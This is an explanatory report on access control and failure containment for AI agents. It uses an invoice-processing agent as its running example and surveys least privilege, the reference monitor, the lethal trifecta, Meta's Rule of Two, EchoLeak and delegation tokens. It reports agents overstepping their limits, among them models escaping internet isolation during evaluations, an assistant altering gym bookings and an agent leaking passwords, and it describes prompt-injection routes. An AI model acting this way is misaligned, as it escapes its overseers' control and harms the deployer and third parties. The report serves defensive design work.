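# Access control and failure containment in AI agent deployments

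## What an AI agent deployment is made of and what containment means

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. A tool is any function or service the agent can call, such as one that sends mail, queries a database or runs code. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork, which requires agents to log in to services and to read and change company records. Access control is the part of computer security that determines which programs may do what to which data. Containment means keeping the effects of a failure, whatever its cause, within limits set in advance. The two are connected because an agent's access sets an upper limit on the damage it can do, though only a rough one, since a capable agent sometimes finds access that nobody meant to give it.

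*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares today's agents with operating systems, the software that runs a computer's programs and keeps them from interfering with each other. It finds that within about three years, agents gained the ability to read and write files, start other programs and further agents, fetch web pages, install third-party extensions and save their state between sessions. Operating systems do the same things with protections that took five decades to build, but agents gained few of those protections.

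### One invoice, from inbox to payment

A company might use an agent to handle 500 supplier invoices a day. An accounts manager assigns the task, and the agent reads a shared inbox, looks up contracts in a document store and prepares payments.

The harness, the ordinary software around the model, acts first. It assembles the context, which is all the text available to the model when it chooses its next step. Here the context consists of the company's standing instructions, the manager's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the supplier's email with its attachment. The harness sends this to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. The model returns text that includes a tool call, in this case a structured request to fetch the supplier's contract.

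So far nothing has happened outside the model. The harness reads the request, applies any rules it has, and forwards the request to the document store with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a service that its holder may act. The store checks the credential and returns the contract. The harness adds the contract to the context and the loop starts again, perhaps with a call to the payment system. At six rounds per invoice, the agent would make 3,000 tool calls a day, more than any clerk will read.

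By the time the model proposes a payment, its context mixes text from the company, the document store and the supplier. Li and colleagues stress that the model cannot tell these sources apart. The payment system receives a credential and a request, but not the reasons for the request. The agent's authority, meaning everything its credentials and permissions allow, determines what it can do there and is usually broader than the task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, gives the rule that a connection to a tool is not permission to use everything the tool exposes.

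OpenAI warns that a harness provides no isolation by itself. Isolation comes from the environment the harness runs in and the controls around it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar distinction. The model and the harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, but the execution environment and tool access suit conventional controls, which behave the same way every time and can determine how far the damage from a failure spreads.

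### Three causes of failure

Somebody may manipulate the agent, usually through prompt injection. This means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Anyone who knows the address of the invoice inbox can send the agent such text. If the agent follows an instruction in an attachment and changes a supplier's bank details, the company's payments to that supplier go to a stranger.

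The agent may also make mistakes, such as reading a decimal point as a comma or matching an invoice to a sister company's contract. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that language models make mistakes quite often and fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions, usually without flagging them. Errors also compound over a long task. The Frontier Model Forum describes how an agent with persistent memory can keep relying on a false premise long after its source is gone.

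The remaining cause, which is harder to foresee, is that the agent exceeds its remit because doing so helps with the task. In an example from OpenAI's guide that matches the invoice agent, the agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. An employee would have asked a manager, and a conventional program would have stopped because its rules do not cover renewals.

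In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed an ABC News report about a member of the public whose AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse that. The harm was small and the account rests on one news report, but the report mentions no attacker, and the user had asked only for a booking. The agency calls this behaviour specification gaming, in which an agent technically meets an objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended.

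These causes need different fixes, and it may take days after the event to work out which one was responsible. They look alike to the payment system because in each case it receives a valid credential with a well-formed request to pay the wrong account.

### Containment and prevention

Prevention makes a failure less likely, for example by training a model to resist injected instructions, filtering incoming mail or wording the task more clearly. Containment limits the damage, on the assumption that some failures will still occur. The Frontier Model Forum illustrates the difference with a prompt injection that succeeds in two settings. The injection has little effect in a tight sandbox, which is an isolated environment meant to keep running code from affecting anything outside it. Where the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials, the same injection can lead to data theft or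 unauthorised changes to systems.

In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey the research and see defences moving in this direction at the point where a model's decisions turn into actions. Their reason is that a small error of control, which might produce only a bad sentence from a model on its own, becomes a wrong click, a submitted form or a running program when the model has tools.

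Containment therefore depends on the effects an agent completes, and it can hold despite a good deal of misbehaviour that never takes effect. OpenAI describes a coding agent that a developer has asked to fix a bug. The code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent may well try to follow them, but the repository's policies block the unsafe change, and the agent can propose a fix without having the authority to merge it. The attempt wastes some time, but nothing reaches production.

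The usual measure of all this is the blast radius, the most harm that a failed or hijacked component can do before something outside it intervenes. OpenAI breaks the idea into parts that a deployer can estimate:

- The reachable surface is the data and systems the agent can get to, the actions it can take there and the destinations it can send things to.
- The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible once the controls have done their work.
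- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can bring about before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision.

The invoice agent's job is to prepare payments, but its credential determines whether it can also release them. If the company issued a single credential that covers both, the maximum completed effect is the loss of the entire account balance. If the credential covers preparation only and a person signs each release, the worst outcome is 500 bad drafts in a queue, provided the person reads them before signing. An agent that can read every contract and answer mail from the shared inbox can also send a contract to a competitor, and requiring signatures on payments will not stop that. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that summarises customer cases, noting that approval can hold back the outgoing message but does not undo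 the fact that the agent has read the cases.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes containment as nested layers, from a sandbox around the process, through restrictions on files and network, to caps on request rates and spending. It notes that tighter layers leave the agent able to do less, and sensibly recommends the tightest containment in which the agent can still finish its task. The paper also says that the sandbox of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, guarantees bounded damage. That claim is too strong, because a sandbox is software and limits damage only until something inside finds a way out.

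### Why capability matters

OpenAI reports that during internal security evaluations in July 2026, its models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The incident led to the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By then, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the best agents could reliably plan and carry out long sequences of actions on their own. The Australian Signals Directorate, in its notice on the gym bookings, told organisations that run online services to consider that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly and at scale.

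This means a flaw that is harmless with a fixed script may not be harmless with an agent. Suppose the document store has a forgotten folder whose permissions are wrong. A script that fetches contracts by number can run for ten years without opening that folder, because none of its code refers to it. An agent that fails to find a contract reads the error message, lists what else is there and tries another tool, so it may open the folder the same afternoon. Li and colleagues found a related weakness in experiments on three command-line coding agents. The access checks sat in individual tools, so a file change that the file tool refused, which would have stopped a weak program, still went through using the shell, the general-purpose command line.

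### The reference monitor

Computer security faced a similar shift half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and commissioned a panel to work out how. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that the designers of existing systems had assumed a benign environment and that their controls were meant "to contain accidents or errors". The panel instead planned for the threat of a user who has legitimate access and can run programs of his own choosing. An agent with a command line is in much the same position, whether or not anyone intends harm.

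Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what that program's user may do. He pictures the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. The invoice agent's row would allow reading under "inbox" and "contracts" and preparing under "payments", with every other cell empty. An implementation has to meet three requirements:

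- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that a program can alter protects nothing.
- The system must invoke it every time. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works.

Anderson applied these to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system. Its hardware confined each program to its own memory, except when the supervisor program acted on a user's behalf. Treating the supervisor as the monitor did not help, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

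Li and colleagues apply the same requirements to agents and conclude that rules written into the prompt satisfy none of them. Other text in the context can change how the model applies a rule, nothing forces the model to check the rule before each call, and no one can test a large model exhaustively. The researchers also looked in agents for 116 mechanisms described in operating-system textbooks. Only 11 carried over intact and 65 were missing, most of them protections. The count excludes any sandbox around the agent, so it does not show that sandboxed deployments are defenceless, but it suggests that the checking has to happen outside the model.

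Even a perfect monitor enforces only the policy it has. *Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor for agents' tool calls, with mathematical proofs for its core functions. The proofs don't protect against rules missing from the policy or a compromised company directory, which can lead the monitor to follow its lookup rule correctly and still get the wrong address. Similarly, an invoice agent whose supplier register contains a fraudster's account number will make a fully authorised payment to the fraudster.

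### Least privilege, safe defaults and complete mediation

Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. They offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

The best-known principle is least privilege, under which every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it has been a principle of containment from the start. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

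The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If the company forgets to list a supplier among those the agent may pay, the payment fails and somebody soon complains. If the company instead lists forbidden accounts and forgets one, a payment to that account goes through, perhaps unnoticed. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide uses "fail-safe" in a looser sense, for agents that stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That is useful, but it works only if something recognises the uncertainty, which the original principle doesn't require.

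Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in the meantime. The guide describes a customer-support agent that relies on permissions it obtained at start-up. If an attacker compromises a scheduling component connected to the agent, the stale "allow" decisions give the attacker access to account functions that should have required a fresh check for each request.

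The remaining principles are also relevant to agents. Economy of mechanism, keeping the design small and simple, is close to Anderson's third requirement. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys held by different parties. Least common mechanism means limiting the components that users share, because each one is a potential path between them. Open design means not relying on secrecy about how the protection works, and psychological acceptability means using controls that people will routinely apply correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

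### The confused deputy

A program can hold a legitimate privilege, pass every check and still do damage on behalf of someone who lacks that privilege. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers who used its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in the company's system directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the billing records were stored. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

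Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company for the statistics and the customer for the output, with no way to indicate which it was using. Checking file names would not have helped for long, since there were other sensitive files and some requests to write in that directory were legitimate. He favoured capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and authorise its use. A customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, but could not make it write to the billing file without a ticket for that file too.

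The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler, but is less likely to be able to distinguish between the parties it serves. The company gives it the authority to pay, while the supplier, who has no authority over the company's money, gives it the account number. In a procurement example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guide, an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted identity made every request.

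Hardy insists that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when someone added the licence, and discovering this would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. An agent that chooses its own steps has no fixed list of such situations, so whoever deploys it has to start instead with what its credentials let it access.

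## Mapping what an agent can read, change and reach

Mapping an agent's reachable surface means listing the data it can read, the actions it can perform and the destinations it can send to. OpenAI suggests starting with individual components and then combining them. For each key or token, the deployer identifies which services would be affected if it were stolen. For each tool, the deployer lists every action it exposes, because searching a ticket system and administering it carry very different risks, even when one connection allows both.

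The obvious entries in the map come from the invoice agent's job, which is to read the inbox and the contracts, prepare payments and answer suppliers. The other entries cover what its connections permit beyond that job. For example, if its mail connection can search the whole inbox, the agent can read every price suppliers have quoted by email. OpenAI also wants the deployer to record which low-trust inputs can influence the agent's plan, and which effects would be hard to detect afterwards. The real supplier will complain about a wrong payment, but a leaked contract may never be noticed.

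The effective blast radius is the harm an agent could do across its reachable surface, minus the harm that enforced controls prevent. A sentence in the prompt about large payments does not reduce it. OpenAI classes a second model that reviews actions as advisory, and warns against relying on advisory controls alone where an effect must never happen automatically. A limit inside the payment system does reduce the blast radius, but large losses can remain possible. If the system refuses any payment above €5,000, an agent that releases 500 payments a day can still take €2.5 million out of the account daily.

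### Indirect paths

Some destinations don't appear in the name of any tool. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the prompts and may receive the retrieved documents and tool results, so it belongs on the map. Shared services also belong there, such as a package store that otherwise isolated workloads use to fetch software components.

Combinations of tools also create paths. One of OpenAI's examples is access to sensitive data combined with a way to send it. Another is a command line combined with unrestricted egress (outbound network traffic to any destination), which can bypass restrictions the deployer has placed on other tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, which is tedious to review but feasible.

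The map also goes out of date. An update may give a connector that only reads today a write action or a new destination, without anyone at the company having chosen to add it. OpenAI recommends keeping newly exposed actions switched off until the connection's owner has reviewed them.

### Five boundaries

To show what could go wrong at each connection, Jing and colleagues divide an agent system at five boundaries. They give each boundary a contract that sets how far the system should trust what crosses it, and what authority, capabilities and stored state go with it. Crossing a boundary is a violation only when what crosses has more effect on the other side than the contract allows. For instance, a supplier's email may provide an account number for the agent to compare with the register, but may not change the register.

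- **User-agent.** The user's text should remain a request that ranks below the developer's rules. Isolation fails if a clerk's message overrides the company's payment policy, perhaps several sessions later through the agent's memory.
- **Agent-tool.** Tools should extend what the agent can do without taking over its decisions. Failure can begin before the first call, because the model reads the tools' descriptions when choosing among them and a misleading description can steer the choice.
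- **Agent-execution.** This is where a decision becomes an act. If the harness runs whatever the model produces, code that the model has just written can open a file of credentials.
- **Agent-agent.** A message from another agent should be a contribution of limited weight. Isolation fails if the payment agent accepts a colleague's word that an invoice is genuine, when an attacker has already misled the colleague.
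- **System-environment.** Web pages, emails and retrieved documents should remain observations. The failure here is that the text of an invoice acquires the standing of a command, or ends up in memory as an established fact.

Jing and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest boundary it violated and treat later violations as propagation. If an instruction in an attachment leads to a payment to a stranger, the failure belongs to the system-environment boundary, even though the payment was made at the execution boundary. This rule helps find the cause, but for containment, the last boundary that could have stopped the payment matters at least as much.

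Assigning an attack to a boundary also takes judgment, as Jing and colleagues acknowledge. They put hidden instructions in tool outputs under agent-tool and hidden instructions in emails under system-environment, but the invoice agent receives its email through a tool, so either label fits. Tracing the whole path from outside text to completed effect helps a deployer more than choosing a label. Their survey also found that tests are fairly mature for the user-agent and system-environment boundaries but less systematic for execution and for traffic between agents, so there is less evidence about the point where decisions turn into actions.

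### The lethal trifecta

One combination of entries on the map deserves its own search: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching the data and sending it out, because the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions by their source.

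By June 2025 Willison could list more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. That fix is unavailable when users combine tools themselves, because no single vendor then controls all three ingredients. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data services, encourages such combinations. Sometimes a single connection supplies all three ingredients. Willison describes an MCP server for the code-hosting service GitHub that could read public issues filed by anyone, read private repositories and publish changes.

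He has little faith in products meant to detect malicious instructions. Vendors advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security, and an attacker can rephrase an instruction endlessly. He advises users to avoid the combination altogether.

However, the trifecta covers only data theft. It doesn't cover an injected instruction that makes the invoice agent pay a stranger, because no secret leaves the company.

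### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea to cover such cases. Its three properties are:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] The agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] The agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an agent should be able to do at most two of the following within a session, the period in which it works from one context: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should not run autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to validate its actions. Meta adapted the rule from Google's Chromium browser project, whose 2019 guideline, quoted in Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025), allows code to combine at most two of three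 risk factors: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Each choice has drawbacks, as Meta's examples show. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details gives up [C], so the user must confirm every booking and the assistant cannot visit web addresses it has constructed itself. A research assistant that browses freely and fills in forms gives up [B]. It works in a sandboxed browser without the user's logged-in sessions, so it cannot reach anything behind a login. A coding agent that changes production systems gives up [A] by filtering everything it reads according to who wrote it. The filter removes much of what outsiders have written about the agent's problem, and people have to review material that was blocked by mistake.

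An agent's configuration can also change while it is running. Meta describes an agent that starts with access to the open web but not to internal systems. It then makes a one-way switch that gives it internal access and removes its ability to communicate.

The table below removes the invoice agent's permissions one at a time and shows whether an outsider's email could still lead to a contract or price list leaving the company. We assume the agent can prepare payments but not release them.

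| Permission removed | Is the combination broken? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail from unknown senders | Only partly, since known suppliers' emails and contracts are also outside text | A clerk handles every new supplier |
| Reading the contract store | No, since the inbox still holds other suppliers' prices | The agent cannot check invoices against contracts |
| Preparing payments | No, since mail can still leave | The agent no longer does its main job |
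| Sending mail | Yes, if the agent has no other way out | A clerk sends the replies |

Only the last removal both breaks the combination and leaves most of the job intact. Restricting replies to addresses in the supplier register would be less disruptive, and Meta accepts sending to trusted recipients as a way of limiting [C]. But one supplier's competitor may well be on the same register. If the company later lets the agent release payments, the agent will regain [C] despite the mail restriction.

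Willison liked the rule, but in *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and state changes "safe", although it can do harm without any access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change things only where it doesn't matter, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but it leaves the deployer to decide which systems are sensitive, and that is easy to get wrong. For example, an assistant removed someone from a gym's waiting list, which few people would have considered a sensitive system beforehand.

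Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, and a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta concedes that the rule is a poor fit for some sought-after uses, such as background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. Unattended invoice processing is close to such a case.

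### EchoLeak

All of these methods depend on a complete map. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail and documents. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes a vulnerability that let an outsider with no account at the company extract data by sending a single email, even if the recipient did nothing. The email entered Copilot's context alongside private material, and some of that material then went to a server the attacker controlled. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) classes it as another instance of the trifecta.

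Any customer's map would have included two of the ingredients, because Copilot is meant to read mail and documents. The exfiltration path was harder to see, because the data left through the answer Copilot wrote for its own user. A deployer who looked only for tools that send data would have missed it. Microsoft had a classifier for injected instructions and a mechanism for redacting links, but the attack got past both.

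Aim Labs, the security group that found the flaw, reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 on the standard ten-point scale and reports no evidence of malicious use. The fix required no action from customers. But the attack route ran inside Microsoft's product, so customers who mapped Copilot's access could at best have spotted the risk while they waited for the fix.

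### Anthropic's business systems

A map of what an agent can reach may miss paths through third-party software. In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, told the AI company Anthropic that Cathedral's agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), the agents exploited vulnerabilities in business software made by other companies. Cathedral's draft report, which the Washington Post reviewed, said this took under 12 hours and gave access to information including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Because the agents were the intruders, the case doesn't test how well Anthropic contains its own agents.

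Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations with its model Claude, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to breach Anthropic's own software, which matters when interpreting the 12-hour figure.

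Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian news report, quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic blocked the access the same day. Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendor confirmed a fix.

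Cathedral called the episode a wake-up call for every company in America. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Both companies have an interest in having their version believed, and Yildirim notes that one of Cathedral's founders was reportedly involved in an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

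However, they do not dispute the route. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation and judged the problem significant. According to 凤凰网, he thinks that outside applications connected to company systems are a risk for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

The invoice company probably has such applications too, perhaps a scanning service that reads attachments or a sales tool that synchronises with the inbox. The agent may never call them, but an intruder who gets in through one can read what the agent reads and may be able to plant text for the agent to find. OpenAI suggests asking vendors for their threat models and past security audits before connecting their applications. An audit cannot list flaws that nobody has found, so the map should also record what each vendor's login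 can access.

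## Giving an agent an identity and limited authority

Before the invoice agent can log in, the company has to decide which account the agent will use. The agent can use the accounts manager's login, share a service account with other programs, or have its own account.

### Whose identity the agent uses

Giving the agent the manager's login is the quickest option to set up, but it lets the agent do everything the manager can do, such as approving expense claims. The payment system records her name against every payment, so an investigator cannot tell which ones she made herself. Cutting off the agent also means changing her password.

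Brown (2026), in *The Insider Problem*, relays a CNBC report that JPMorgan Chase told analysts in October 2026 it would not let outside agents act in customers' accounts. A spokeswoman said that logging in with a customer's banking credentials is not safe. An outside agent can still see some data, such as a balance, through a read-only connector, but it cannot send money or pay a bill. The bank also has a commercial interest in this policy, since it is piloting its own agent that moves customers' money. Its technical objection is still sound, because a bank that receives the customer's own password cannot tell the agent from the customer and so cannot give the agent less access.

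A service account is a login for software. Companies often share one among several programs, so the account has every permission that any of them needs. If a payroll export uses the same account as the invoice agent, the agent can read salaries. Sharing a credential makes it hard to tell which program acted, and revoking it stops all of them. A shared credential was also involved in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

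Giving an agent its own account lets each service record, restrict and cut off the agent separately. But suppose ten clerks use the agent, and only two of them may open the company's legal contracts. If the document store checks only the agent's account, which can open everything, the other eight can get the contracts through the agent. This makes the agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. To prevent this, each request must identify both the agent and the user it is acting for, and the store must allow only what both may do.

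### How broad and long-lived the credentials are

Many services issue credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in another on a user's behalf. The user approves a request, and the service gives the program a token limited to named scopes, such as "read mail". The program never receives the user's password. However, scopes are usually broad, and many tokens last for months or can be renewed without asking the user again.

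The theft of tokens from Salesloft in 2025 shows the harm that standing access can allow. Salesloft sold Drift, a chat agent that customers had connected to their records in Salesforce, a customer database. According to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, attackers stole Drift's OAuth tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August to export data from Salesforce, then searched it for further credentials such as cloud access keys. More than 700 organisations may have been affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Because the tokens were valid and customers had given Drift standing access, the attackers did not need to manipulate the chat agent or find a flaw in Salesforce.

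An agent can also expose credentials by itself. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding agent that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. The agent collected all the variables set on the computer, where programs often keep credentials, and leaked live passwords.

In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) propose keeping an agent's credentials in a separate component, called a custodian, so that the agent cannot leak them. The custodian either makes an approved call itself or issues a credential that works only for that call. This protects against credential theft more than misuse, since a hijacked agent can still request any call it is allowed to make.

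Short token lifetimes have a similar limit. The invoice agent makes 3,000 calls in an eight-hour day, or about 31 in the life of a five-minute token. A thief can use a stolen token for five minutes at most, but a hijacked agent keeps receiving new ones. Only narrower permissions reduce the harm in both cases.

### How authority narrows when an agent delegates

The invoice agent may ask a second agent to compare invoices with contracts. If it passes on its own token, the second agent can also prepare payments, although it only needs to read the invoices and contracts.

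The remedy is attenuation: a holder can pass on less authority than it has but never more. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, enforce this with cryptography. Adding a restriction replaces the token's checksum with a new one, calculated from the restriction and the old checksum. The recipient can add more restrictions but cannot remove one, because that would require an earlier checksum that it never received. Wei and Xiong prove that a chain of such delegations never exceeds the original grant if every service along the way verifies the credential and applies the restrictions.

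But limiting each agent separately does not limit what the agents do in total. If two agents may each make one purchase, they can buy two of something the user wanted once. Wei and Xiong therefore add a shared ledger, which reserves money before an agent spends it and refuses any reservation that would exceed the total budget. The ledger must check the budget and reserve the money in a single step, or two agents could both see the same money as available. An attacker could also split a purchase into many tasks, each with a fresh budget. Ten tasks with budgets of €5,000 each can spend €50,000 unless an overall limit covers all of them.

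Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to communicate, does not yet limit the authority one agent passes to another. Its signed "agent card" establishes only who an agent claims to be. An extension called cA2A adds credentials whose authority can only narrow as it is passed on. Wei and Xiong cite a technical report in which cA2A's developers tested 5,400 generated delegation chains and needed about 0.22 milliseconds to verify each step. At that speed, verification time is less of an obstacle than the lack of a common language for services to describe what a delegate may do.

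### What earlier access control assumed

Access control has changed several times as computers took on new kinds of work. Wei and Xiong distinguish five generations of access control and identify an assumption behind each. The middle column of the table below applies each approach to the invoice agent.

| Approach | How it would control the invoice agent | Assumption about the requesting program |
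|---|---|---|
| Access matrix and capabilities (1966–76) | A table entry lets the agent read contracts, or the agent holds an unforgeable ticket for them | Trusted code fixes in advance which requests the program can make |
| Mandatory policies (1973–89) | A system-wide rule, which users cannot override, keeps confidential data from recipients without clearance | Data has a label before the program uses it and keeps the label afterwards |
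| Roles (1992–2001) | The agent gets the permissions of an accounts clerk | A program running under a role behaves as the role's designers expected |
| Attributes and usage control (2004–14) | Access depends on facts such as the department or time of day, and can end during use | The facts are up to date, and the system can judge each request separately |
| OAuth and zero trust (2012–20) | The agent presents a token with limited scopes, and services check every request, even from inside the company network | The organisation chose the software and knows how it will behave |

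These assumptions are reasonable for a conventional invoice program. Its developers decided which records it opens and in what order, so an administrator can read the code or its documentation and grant the permissions the program needs. An agent's model determines its requests as it runs, so even its developers cannot list them beforehand.

Wei and Xiong somewhat overstate how much early designers trusted programs. In 1972, Anderson's panel was already planning for users who wrote hostile programs. An access matrix can confine a hostile program, or an agent, to the files its user may open. But it cannot distinguish permitted requests that serve the user's task from those that don't, and this matters more when a program can combine its permissions in ways nobody planned.

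### Where agents break the assumptions

Wei and Xiong describe seven "fractures" between classical access control and agents, one of which concerns least privilege. The invoice agent could compare a contract with an invoice itself, or upload both to an online comparison service. An administrator could grant exactly the permissions needed for the upload and still allow too much access, because the agent could have made the comparison without disclosing the contract. Least privilege therefore has to cover the choice of plan as well as the permissions for it.

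Another weakness is that permissions usually specify a tool but not the consequences of using it. Permission to send mail does not limit what the agent sends or to whom. If an update changes what a tool does, the old permission still applies.

Restrictions also get lost between systems. A manager may tell the agent to send a summary to Alice, but the agent's credential grants a general permission to send mail, and the mail server checks only that the credential is valid. Each component works as designed, but none checks that the recipient is Alice.

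Outsiders can write some of the context, so Wei and Xiong treat prompt injection as an attack on the inputs to access control as well as a weakness of the model.

An agent's authority also changes as it works. The agent uses up its budget, and if it retries a payment after losing its connection, it can pay the same invoice twice. Revoking its access to a contract does not remove a copy already in its context. The remaining problems are delegation, described above, and the spread of agents to phones and other devices, where their actions may not be visible to a cloud service.

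### Granting effects instead of tool permissions

To address these problems, Wei and Xiong propose that a user or organisation should authorise an agent to produce a set of effects for a particular task. An effect consists of an action, the resource it acts on, any recipients and, where relevant, an amount. "Prepare a payment of up to €5,000 to supplier 118" is an effect, whereas "use the payment tool" is not.

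A grant service issues the grant before the agent starts. Besides the permitted effects, the grant contains:

- conditions that must be met first, such as a manager's approval
- the sources that may fill in details the grant leaves open
- limits on time, spending and delegation

Each service also needs an effect contract, a signed description of everything a call could cause, including effects on third parties. Before a call runs, an enforcement point outside the model checks that the grant permits everything in the contract, and it refuses any call that has no contract. This check keeps the system safe if the contract lists every effect the call really has, but the enforcement point cannot verify that the list is complete.

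Wei and Xiong illustrate this with an assistant that prepares an expense summary and may send it only to the user's manager, Alice. One receipt contains an instruction to copy in Bob from finance. The model may follow it, but the grant does not allow disclosure to Bob, so the enforcement point blocks the message. If the user had allowed the assistant to send the summary to either Alice or Bob, the receipt could have influenced who received it. Similarly, if a grant allows payment to "any registered supplier", an injected instruction can determine which supplier is paid.

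The model, called AGAC, comes with five theorems, each of which holds under stated hypotheses:

- Delegation never adds authority, if every service verifies the credentials and applies the grant.
- Outside text cannot widen a grant, if grants and contracts arrive through a signed channel separate from the context.
- Every effect that occurs is within the grant, if the contracts are complete and no call bypasses the enforcement points.
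- Agents cannot exceed a shared budget, if a reliable ledger reserves the money in a single step.
- No restriction is lost between services, if the services pass on labels (which record where data came from and how sensitive it is) and the meaning of each restriction intact.

The proofs are short because they assume much of what they need, and some of those assumptions will be hard to meet. A company cannot see inside a vendor's service, so it has to infer the service's contract from documentation, tests and observed behaviour. If the contract omits an effect, the enforcement point allows that effect without warning. Someone who steals a signing key could issue false contracts, and even one service without an enforcement point leaves a gap. Neither MCP nor A2A currently has fields for the labels.

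AGAC is a specification, and nobody has measured it in operation. Wei and Xiong propose metrics, such as the share of granted effects a task uses, but have not validated them at scale. They also leave open whether the extra components would add too much overhead for ordinary use. They compared 55 recent systems with their model, and none covered all five of its parts: the grant, the plan, delegation, data flow and changing state. A deployer therefore cannot buy the whole design today, but the comparison doesn't show that existing systems are unsafe, since Wei and Xiong chose the parts.

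### Permissions on resources

Some systems implement part of the idea. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) object that an agent usually gets access to all of an application or none of it, so it needs access to an entire calendar just to add one event. Their framework attaches permissions to resources, such as the events in June 2026, and to actions, such as read, write and create.

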